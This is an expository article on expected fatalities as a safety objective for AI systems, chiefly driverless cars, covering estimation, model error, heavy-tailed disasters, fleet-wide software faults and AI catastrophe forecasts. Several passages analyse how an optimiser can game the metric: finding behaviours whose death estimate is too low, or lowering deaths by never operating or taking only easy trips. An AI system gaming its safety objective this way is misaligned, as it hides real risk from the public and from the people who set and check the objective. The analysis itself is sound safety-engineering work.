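# Expected Fatalities as a Safety Objective for AI Systems: Estimation and Gaming

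## What expected fatalities measures and how an AI system can be held to it

A system's expected number of fatalities is the average number of deaths it would cause, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Safety engineers have long calculated it for chemical plants, flood defences and rocket launches. Self-driving cars have made it a candidate for judging AI systems too, because a car controlled by software can kill people directly and the authorities already count road deaths.

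If *p*(*n*) is the probability that exactly *n* people die during a stated amount of use, then

*E*(*N*) = Σ *n* · *p*(*n*),

where the sum runs over every possible number of deaths. The "stated amount of use" belongs to the definition: ten expected deaths mean one thing for a single flight and quite another for a year of a nation's driving.

### Totals, rates and curves

Several other measures can be derived from this sum. *Risk Metrics*, a page of definitions from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists the common ones. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies from the hazard within a year. If *n* people all have the same individual risk, the expected deaths per year are *n* times that risk. Where the risk varies by location, Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* calculates expected deaths by integrating individual risk over the area, weighted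 by population density. A fatality rate divides expected deaths by exposure, which is the amount of use over which harm is counted, in miles, hours, flights or patients. The workplace version gives expected deaths per 100 million hours worked, roughly what 1,000 people accumulate in 50 years of work.

Total expected deaths can rise even when the risk to each individual stays the same. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a fairly safe car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. If 1,000 people buy it, the country can expect one such death in a century. If 10 million buy it, the country can expect 100 every year.

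Neither figure shows whether people die one at a time or thousands together. Engineers show this with an FN curve, which plots the probability that *N* or more people die against *N*, usually on logarithmic scales. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* recommends it for comparing scenarios that a single expected total lumps together. The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths, because an accident with five deaths adds its probability to five points of the curve (one or more deaths, two or more, and so on up to five). *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), guidance for rocket operators from the US Federal Aviation Administration, states this result and draws such a curve for light aircraft. Of 12,644 fatal accidents between 1982 and 2019, 117 killed someone on the ground, and the area under the curve is about 0.01 ground deaths per accident.

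Two systems with the same expected fatalities can have very different death counts over a decade. System A causes ten deaths a year, each in a separate accident. System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single disaster that kills 10,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expectation of ten deaths a year. An inspector who watches them for a decade will count about a hundred deaths from A, but will probably count none from B (the probability is 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99).

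Some regulators write this difference into their limits. The Dutch limit line for industrial installations, which TU Delft's chapter reproduces, requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. A "risk-neutral" line would require only a tenfold drop. For national totals a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed adding three standard deviations to the expectation and keeping the sum below 100β, where β depends on how voluntary the activity is and equals 1 for driving a car. If A's accidents are independent, its standard deviation is about 3.2 and its score about 19, well within the limit. B's standard deviation is about 316 and its score about 958. (The chapter works a smaller pair of its own, with one death against a hundred, and gives the hundred-death system a standard deviation of 0.1. The right value is about 1.0, so the contrast is much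 larger than the printed table suggests.)

System B is hypothetical, but real autonomous systems may well resemble it somewhat. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) raise the possibility that such systems will have fewer daily accidents but a higher maximum loss. For example, one bad software update could reach a whole fleet overnight.

### A record, a condition and a target

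People put the number to three uses, and each puts more pressure on it than the one before.

The mildest use is as a record of past safety. US roads had 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2019. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) stresses that this is an observed rate, not a target level of safety. A record is only a sample for estimating expected fatalities, as B's decade with no recorded deaths shows. A company that wants a better record without better safety can dispute which deaths count, but the deaths have already happened, and people outside the company usually know about them.

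A condition for release is more demanding. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives one for collisions rather than deaths: E[*N*c/*K*] ≤ ε, where *N*c is the number of collisions, *K* is the distance travelled and ε is a ceiling fixed in advance. Two bodies of law already contain ceilings of this kind.

- The US rules for commercial spaceflight, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, allow a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 1 in 10,000. Casualties here include serious injuries.
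- The European Union's regulation on driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 in EUR-Lex's text, has a footnote with an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it. They must also show that their system adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

Expected fatalities must be estimated before any deaths occur, normally by an applicant with a product waiting for approval. A modest change in an assumption can turn a fail into a pass. The launch rules partly address this by requiring results at least as conservative as those that past mishaps and tests would give. In addition to limiting expected casualties, the rules cap the risk to any one member of the public at 1 in a million per launch and have a separate provision for catastrophes. Under that provision,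 an operator must either keep the casualties expected *once a given failure has happened* below 0.001, have a means of aborting the flight, or have a long record of reliability. System B, with 10,000 deaths expected once its failure has happened, would exceed that threshold by a factor of ten million.

The most demanding use of expected fatalities is as the quantity that a system itself minimises. A car's planning software might predict the harm from each possible manoeuvre and choose the lowest, or engineers might train a system with predicted deaths as a penalty in its reward function, the numerical score that training maximises. An earlier, simpler case appears in the launch rules, which require engineers to set the criteria for destroying a rocket in flight so as to avoid an abort that puts the public at more risk than flying on. People compare those two options in advance and can check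 the comparison. A planner, however, may compare thousands of options every second, and training adjusts a very large number of parameters to lower the penalty. If the estimate is too low for some behaviour, a search that large is likely to find it, even if nobody intends to cheat. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

### Why anyone would want a single number

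Even so, a single quantity, fixed beforehand, has an advantage over a long list of separate safety measures. It lets an outsider compare two cars, or a car with a human driver, without first settling which measure matters most. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 measures, some of them economic, and a company free to choose among them after seeing its results will probably pick a flattering one.

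It also brings trade-offs into the open. Suppose a change to driving software would prevent twelve deaths a year in motorway collisions and cause two new ones at pedestrian crossings. Engineers with separate targets for motorways and crossings could argue about the change indefinitely. Anyone who computes the total has to write down both figures, and then finds that the change saves ten lives a year. (Whether it is fair to the pedestrians is another matter, and the total is silent on it.)

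The moral argument for expected fatalities is that the sum counts every life equally, whether a person dies in a crowd or alone. The public does not reason this way. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, compare the hundreds of thousands of people who die each year in motor vehicles with the tens who die in commercial aircraft, and take the difference in what society accepts as a sign that acceptance is subjective. TU Delft's chapter lists tolerated risks from 1 in 100 a year for mountain climbing to 1 in a million for living near a factory. Voluntariness explains much of that range, and it seems a respectable reason to tolerate more risk. Dread of large accidents is harder to defend, because a safety budget based on dread instead of expected deaths will save fewer people. The case for the plain sum is strongest for systems like A, whose many small accidents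 let anyone check the estimate, and weaker for systems like B, where the estimate depends almost entirely on a model.

### Risk is only half of safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh are mainly concerned with this dependence on a model. They wanted a definition of safety that would fit machine learning as well as bridges and boilers, and took one from the engineering literature, chiefly the work of Niklas Möller. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) had already defined safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events."

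An unwanted outcome is a *harm* only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a misfiled email does not qualify. *Risk* is the expected severity of the outcome when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* means that the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because of missing information that someone could in principle gather. Expected fatalities is a measure of risk, with severity counted in deaths. Under these definitions, a system can have low expected fatalities and still be unsafe because nobody knows enough to trust the estimate.

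ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses yet another definition of safety, "absence of unreasonable risk". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that the standard concentrates on malfunctions and implicitly assumes that a vehicle will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design. The standard therefore does little to address situations that the designers did not foresee.

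Standard machine learning has a similar gap. Its usual principle, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model *h* with the lowest average loss over *m* training examples:

*R*emp(*h*) = (1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *L* measures how far the prediction *h*(*x*ᵢ) lies from the true value *y*ᵢ. Replacing prediction error with deaths would make this an average number of deaths per case, which sounds like the right objective. Varshney and Alemzadeh give reasons why it would still not be enough. The training examples may come from conditions unlike those in which the system will run. Even if they come from the right conditions, rare situations may be missing, and there the model's behaviour rests on assumptions built into its design. And averages settle down only over many cases, so a medical model that doctors use on a handful of patients can do far more harm than its average suggests.

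A low fatality rate can hide a specific failure. In one fatal crash, a car in self-driving mode failed to brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky. It was the first known death in over 130 million miles, which is at most about 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives 1.18 for all US roads in 2016. One death is far too few to establish a rate, and the two figures cover different driving. But even a reliable figure of 0.77 would not have shown that the car could fail to brake for a white truck.

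Their suggestions for reducing uncertainty as well as risk include a safety margin and a reject option. For the safety margin, let θ stand for the unknown facts about the world, *R*(*h*, θ) for the risk of model *h* if those facts hold, and *R*\*(θ) for the lowest risk that someone who knew those facts could have achieved with any model. The designer picks the *h* that keeps the worst case of *R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ) small. With the reject option, a model declines to give a prediction it cannot make reliably, and a person takes over.

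Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists reject the distinction because they think probabilities can capture every kind of uncertainty. On that view, an analyst who doubts the model should average over several models, which includes the doubt in the expectation. This is coherent, and it justifies using the expected number of deaths to choose between two options today, but that number doesn't show whether a system is worth testing further. Suppose everyone agrees that one system will cause ten deaths a year, while another will cause one a year with probability 0.9 and 91 a year with probability 0.1. Both averages are ten, but the second system would plainly be worth testing for a few months before selling it to millions.

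### The system that stands still

A simpler problem with a bare total is that the surest way to minimise it is never to operate. A car that stays in its garage kills nobody, and a medical model that uses the reject option on every patient makes no fatal mistakes. Neither is useful, and the deaths may just happen elsewhere. If people drive 100 million miles themselves because an automated fleet stayed parked, about one person will die at the 2019 fatality rate, and the fleet's total won't include that death.

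So the objective has to account for exposure. Dividing deaths by miles is not enough, because zero deaths over zero miles is undefined, and a system that can choose its own trips can lower its rate by accepting only the easy ones. The objective therefore needs to either minimise expected deaths while requiring a certain amount of service, such as a set of trips the system must complete, or maximise service under a ceiling on the death rate.

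Existing rules take versions of this approach. The launch regulations tie several abort criteria to whether the rocket can still achieve a "useful mission", so they allow some risk for the sake of a useful flight. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for self-parking cars. In one, the car must stop before an object in its path and continue once the path is clear, so a car that never restarts fails. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) similarly argues on commercial grounds that a self-driving programme needs both safety guarantees and the ability to support millions of cars, and that without them it risks a "winter" for the whole field.

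The choice of denominator can determine whether a system passes. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the US figure of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles equals about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, more than three times the indicative European ceiling. At 9 miles an hour, the same rate per mile equals that ceiling. A slow shuttle could therefore meet an hourly criterion while killing as many people per mile as the average American driver. Rates per vehicle mile ignore how many people are aboard. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* compares roads with airlines this way, which treats an airliner carrying a hundred people like a car carrying one. The numerator also needs care because deaths and fatal crashes give different rates. The US figure of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles corresponds to 1.02 fatal crashes.

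Finally, no rate reflects the increase in total deaths as use grows. The European scheme originally limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, which restrained the total whatever the rate. The 2026 regulation removes that cap for automated valet parking, the first use exempted from it, but leaves the footnote on fatalities per hour unchanged. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 1,500 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year would cause about one death every two years, and a million would cause 300 a year.

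## Theory: how a wrong model distorts the expectation

An expected number of deaths depends on a model, and the model may be wrong. For a system that looks very safe, the chance of a model error can add far more deaths to the expectation than the model's estimate does.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked through the arithmetic for disasters that physicists had put at next to nothing, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability of catastrophe *given that the report's argument is sound*. To get the actual probability, a reader has to add the cases in which the argument fails. The same goes for deaths. If *q* is the probability that the model is seriously wrong, then

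*E*(*N*) = (1 − *q*) · *E*(*N* | model right) + *q* · *E*(*N* | model wrong).

Suppose a company's model estimates that its driverless car causes 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The case where the model is right adds just under 10⁻⁹ to the expected rate, and the case where it is wrong adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred times the company's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. This total is slightly above the indicative European ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour, although the company's figure is only a hundredth of that ceiling.

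Here, further work to cut the model's own estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would lower the total by only about 1 per cent. An applicant may do that work anyway, because the smaller figure looks better in an application. Reducing *q*, or limiting the damage if the model is wrong (with a low speed limit, for example), would lower the total more.

Nobody seems to have measured *q* for the safety models of cars, but Ord and colleagues collect error rates from other fields. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. A key safety argument for the RHIC, an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance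 of error overall. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the RHIC's safety case after it had been running for five years. Their corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original one, so a flaw doesn't always mean the danger was greater. Compared with these error rates, one in a thousand looks generous to the company.

Errors can also enter at different levels, such as the calculation or the model, and a check that catches one kind can miss another. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and rechecking the calculations would not have revealed the omission. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

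Doubt about a model should raise a very small estimate, because the true probability can be far above 10⁻⁹ but barely below it. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, such doubt might just as well lower the estimate. Some chance of error always remains, but they answer that this needn't rule out every activity, because adding independent arguments reduces that chance. The analysis of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider had three arguments, each of which mattered only if the ones before it failed. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong have a 1 in a million chance of both being wrong. Independence is hard to achieve, though. For example, if a simulation and a test track rest on the same assumption about how pedestrians behave, both will give wrong results when that assumption is wrong.

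The weakest part of the formula is the death rate that applies if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. The 10⁻⁴ in the example is about 300 times the hourly rate of the average American driver at 30 miles an hour. A fleet with that rate would cause five deaths on average in 50,000 hours of driving, so a record of no deaths over those hours would almost rule out the error. A steady error of that size would therefore be found soon on public roads, but one that shows up as a single very large disaster could remain undetected for a long time.

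### Disasters that set the mean

In some kinds of accident, the few largest events account for most of the deaths. The usual model is a power law, in which the probability that an event kills more than *x* people is

P(*N* > *x*) = (*x*₀ / *x*)^α for *x* ≥ *x*₀,

where *x*₀ is the smallest event counted and α, the tail index, describes how quickly large events become rare. Events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as events that kill between 100 and 1,000, and the same ratio holds for every further factor of ten. With α = 2 each bracket adds a tenth of the previous one, and the sum settles quickly. With α = 0.7 each bracket adds about twice as much as the one below it, so the sum grows without limit. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

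Such values are common. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents and from cyber risks, and 0.6 to 1.5 for losses from earthquakes. These losses are financial, but Chen and Wang also report indices below 1 for casualties in major earthquakes and pandemics.

The true mean number of deaths can't be infinite, because no event can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built that cap into their estimate. They took 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, and stretched the scale with the function

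φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* · log((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)),

where *Y* is the number of casualties, *L* the smallest conflict counted and *H* the world's population. For every war on record φ(*Y*) is almost the same as *Y*, but it goes to infinity as *Y* approaches *H*. That let them fit an ordinary power-law tail to the stretched data and then convert the result back into a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean. It came out at 1.85 to 2.88 times the plain average of the recorded wars, depending on how small a conflict they included.

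Cirillo and Taleb (2020) repeated the exercise for disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, using 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each. The median death toll was 76,000, the plain average 4.9 million and the corrected mean 7 million. This estimate is much less certain than the one for wars. The tail parameter, 1/α, was 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, compared with about 1.5 and a standard error of 0.12 for wars. A value below 1 would make the mean finite without any cap, and for epidemics such a value is well within two standard errors of the estimate. Both results also depend on the tail keeping its shape far beyond any event that has happened.

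The plain average usually comes out too low because most samples don't contain the events that account for most of the mean. System B of the previous section is an extreme case, in which nearly every decade has no deaths and the rare decade that has them averages 1,000 a year. Power laws have the same effect to a lesser degree. With α = 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20 per cent of cases produce 80 per cent of the total, about nine observations in ten fall below the mean. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates that an average from this distribution needs over a billion more observations than one from a bell curve to be equally reliable.

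A period without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of lower risk. In Cirillo and Taleb's data on wars, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties are 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differ from that average by 114 years. They conclude that sixty years without such a war is far too short to show that the risk has fallen.

Cirillo and Taleb use car accidents as their example of the opposite case, where averages work well. One crash rarely kills more than a handful of people, and it doesn't make the next crash more likely. That is true of cars with human drivers, but it may not be true of cars that all run the same software.

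### One fault in every car

A hypothetical fleet has 10,000 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing one person through a software fault. In System A, the cars fail independently, and the fleet causes about ten deaths every year. In System B, one fault makes all the cars fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, so there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 10,000 deaths. For *M* cars with individual probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is *Mp* in both systems, but the variance is *Mp*(1 − *p*) in System A and *M*²*p*(1 − *p*) in System B, which is *M* times larger.

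Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Let β be the share of each car's risk that comes from a fault common to all. In most years the fleet's record will then show about (1 − β)*Mp* deaths. If the expectation is 10 deaths a year, the record shows 9.9 when β = 0.01, which is a negligible difference, but only 5 when β = 0.5. An inspector who sees a steady 5 deaths a year can't tell whether the expectation is 5, 10 or 500, because the record contains no information about β until the shared fault strikes.

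Ten times as many cars give ten times as much evidence about independent failures, but no more evidence about the danger of a bad update, because each update is a single trial however many cars receive it. Ten years without a disaster is weak evidence that this risk is low. Even if the chance of disaster were 26 per cent a year, one decade in twenty would pass without one. If a disaster killed one person per car in a fleet of 10,000, that risk would mean 2,600 expected deaths a year. A company can truthfully advertise a hundred million miles without a death when those miles tested only a few dozen updates.

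Ord and colleagues give two computing examples of how widely a fault can spread and how long it can go unnoticed. An arithmetic error in Intel's Pentium chip in 1993 affected 3 to 5 million processors. A search routine in the standard Java libraries contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because the bug appeared only when the routine searched very large lists.

A shared fault doesn't always cause many crashes at once, however. If every car in a fleet has trouble seeing white trucks, the cars will still meet white trucks at different times, and the company can stop the fleet after the first crash. System B arises when a shared fault is combined with a shared trigger, such as an update that goes to every car overnight, an attack over the network or a date that the software can't handle. Sending updates to a few hundred cars first removes one of those triggers. This is probably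 more valuable than many further miles of testing, but it wouldn't show up in the fleet's fatality rate.

### Averaging over models

Someone who doubts a model can include several in the calculation and weight them. In the Bayesian version, each model *k* starts with a prior probability, and the data then raise or lower it:

*E*(*N* | data) = Σ *w*ₖ · *E*(*N* | model *k*), where *w*ₖ is proportional to P(data | model *k*) · P(model *k*).

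The formula with *q* is the special case of two models. Bayesians prefer averaging over models to adding a separate category of uncertainty, because an expectation always exists once there is a prior. Anyone who approves or rejects a car acts as if some value of that expectation were right, so they may as well write it down.

An expectation can be infinite. Chen and Wang give the example of the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ. Every possible prize adds one dollar to the expectation, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. The expected number of deaths is always finite, because deaths can't exceed the world's population of about 8 billion. If deaths followed a St Petersburg distribution capped at that number, the mean would be roughly 34. But just over half of that mean would come from disasters with more than 100,000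 deaths, which have a combined probability of 1 in 65,536 and which no one will have seen.

The prior matters just as much. Suppose three engineers disagree about the yearly chance of a common-cause failure that would kill 10,000 people. If an engineer's prior comes from a standard family (beta distributions whose first parameter is 1) and has a mean of 1/*m*, then *T* years without a failure change that mean to 1/(*m* + *T*). Ten clean years give these results:

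| Prior chance of disaster per year | Expected deaths per year at the start | After ten clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 833 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

After a decade, the highest estimate is still 84 times the lowest. The estimates for System A end up much closer. Suppose two engineers initially expect 1 and 50 deaths a year, and each gives that opinion as much weight as one year of data. After ten years and a hundred deaths in total, their estimates are 9.2 and 13.6 deaths a year.

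The Bayesian reply seems right about decisions, and the wide range in the table accurately shows how little we can conclude from ten clean years. The reply works less well for a public standard. System B's published number comes mostly from the prior, so a company that chooses its own prior largely chooses its own result. A regulator could fix the prior before any testing, or require the applicant to pass under the most pessimistic prior that independent experts find credible.

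### Worst cases and bad tails

Passing under the most pessimistic prior is already a step away from averaging. The full worst-case rule drops the weights and chooses the design *h* that does best under whichever facts θ are least favourable to it:

choose *h* to minimise max over θ of *R*(*h*, θ).

The worst-case rule can lead to many extra deaths. Suppose a standard car causes 10 deaths a year if its software is sound and 1,000 if it contains a shared fault. A second design brakes so often that it causes 200 deaths a year through rear-end collisions if the software is sound, but 900 with the fault. The worst-case rule selects the second design because 900 is less than 1,000, even though that design causes 190 more deaths a year if the software is sound, which is more likely.

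Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a milder rule, a safety margin that limits how many more deaths a design causes than the best available one, *R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ), instead of its total deaths. They also allow the ratio *R*(*h*, θ) / *R*\*(θ) in place of the difference. The standard car is never more than 100 deaths above the best available design, while the timid one can be 190 above it, so this rule picks the standard car. The ratio picks it too, since its highest value is 1.11 for the standard car and 20 for the timid one, but in general the ratio treats a rise from one death to two the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Averaging also picks the standard car, unless the chance of a shared fault is above 66 per cent.

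Both versions require judgement, because a Bayesian has to decide how much weight to give each possibility and a worst-case designer has to decide which possibilities to consider. If the designer leaves out an awkward scenario, it gets a weight of zero. If the designer includes every conceivable disaster, the method will favour keeping the car parked.

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, takes a different approach. It is the mean of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the worst 5 per cent it can be written as

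CVaR(*N*) = minimum over *c* of [ *c* + *E*(max(*N* − *c*, 0)) / 0.05 ],

where the minimum occurs when *c* is the 95th percentile. This form is convenient for computers, which can search for the best design and the best *c* at the same time. For System A the result is about 17 deaths a year. For System B, *c* is zero and the result is 10 / 0.05 = 200. So the measure separates two systems with the same expected fatalities, and it does so where a simple percentile fails: the 95th percentile of deaths from System B is zero, which would make it look perfectly safe.

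Conditional value at risk does little to correct for a wrong model. If the yearly chance of System B's disaster is really 1 in 100, its conditional value at risk is 2,000 instead of 200, and its expected fatalities are 100 instead of 10. Both original estimates are too low by a factor of ten because they use the same wrong probability. Conditional value at risk is a reasonable objective for people who mind large disasters more than scattered deaths, but those who distrust the probabilities also need a list of rival models.

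### General-purpose AI

All of these difficulties apply to general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These systems have no equivalent of deaths per mile, many people use copies of the same model, and the harms that worry experts most are very large events that have not happened.

Legislators have so far set thresholds for harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January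 2027. Neither law sets a maximum probability for such incidents, so the thresholds don't limit expected fatalities. They also apply only to single incidents, so a system that contributed to a thousand separate deaths could stay below them.

Probabilities for events of about this size come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 per cent. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 70 per cent, and the median member of the public 35 per cent. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a chance of 1 per cent by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid.

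An event that kills exactly 50 people, with a probability of 62 per cent, adds 31 expected deaths, while a catastrophe that kills 800 million, with a probability of 1 per cent, adds 8 million. Almost the whole expectation therefore comes from the catastrophe estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the expectation by five.

Medians also hide how far experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.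 Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. Someone who treats each researcher as an equally weighted model should use the mean, because an expectation is an average. The mean is roughly three times the median, mostly because a minority gave very high estimates, so someone who wants a smaller number can report the median without saying anything false.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if no new safety measures were introduced. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent reflects uncertainty about that average, not how widely the experts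 differed. The answers can't be converted into deaths, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of the gap between those estimates and the survey's may come from the definitions alone.

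Bioterrorism is the only area where analysts have estimated an expected number of deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that help plan an attack and enable a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which it equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A summary of the report instead gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 2 million per epidemic if those deaths are additional too. The two totals are close only because the summary combines a smaller rise in probability with a deadlier epidemic. Both versions describe all the forecasts as highly uncertain.

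A larger group gave similar probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' lower figure therefore depended on an assumption that became false within months of the survey.

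Experts can at least compare some of their forecasts with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines forecasts of a randomised trial that tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the outcome better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's answers, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved noticeably closer together. The trial tested only one of the steps that lead to an epidemic, so their closer agreement on the overall risk may be due as much to reading each other's answers as to the new data.

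## Counting deaths in driverless fleets on the road

A company can find out whether its driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do by putting the cars on the road and counting deaths. The count doesn't depend on a model of the software or of how pedestrians behave, so it avoids many of the errors described in the previous section. But it requires a very large number of miles, and someone has to decide which deaths to attribute to the fleet.

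### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet kills people at a steady rate of λ per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, and the probability of no deaths at all is e^(−λ*n*). To rule out a rate as high as λ with confidence *C*, the fleet has to drive until a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − *C* at that rate:

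e^(−λ*n*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ.

The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock got the same figure from an almost identical formula. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that distance. At the time, Google's entire fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

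The fleet must drive 423 million miles for 99 per cent confidence but only 64 million for 50 per cent, a level that Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes uses for components.

Each death raises the total mileage a fleet needs to rule out the benchmark rate with 95 per cent confidence, to 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. These figures hold only if the company fixes the mileage beforehand. A company that restarts the count after each death, perhaps because it has since changed the software, will eventually pass, however dangerous its cars are. A fleet as deadly as the benchmark has a 5 per cent chance of passing on any one attempt, and would need to drive about 1.7 billion miles on average to complete 275 million in a row without a death.

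### Why some estimates run to billions of miles

A record with no deaths gives only an upper bound on a fleet's death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate near 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, would require a record of (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the 100-car fleet they consider.

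They also ask how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers, if its true rate λ₁ is 20 per cent below the human rate λ₀. The answer depends on how large a chance of success the company wants:

*n* = λ₁ · ((1.645 + *z*) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence and *z* to the chance of success, which statisticians call power. With *z* = 0 the chance is 50 per cent and the fleet needs about 5 billion miles. With *z* = 0.842 the chance is 80 per cent and it needs about 11 billion. For an improvement of 5 per cent, that second figure rises to 215 billion.

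Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test-driving alone. That was clearly right for a hundred test cars, but fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

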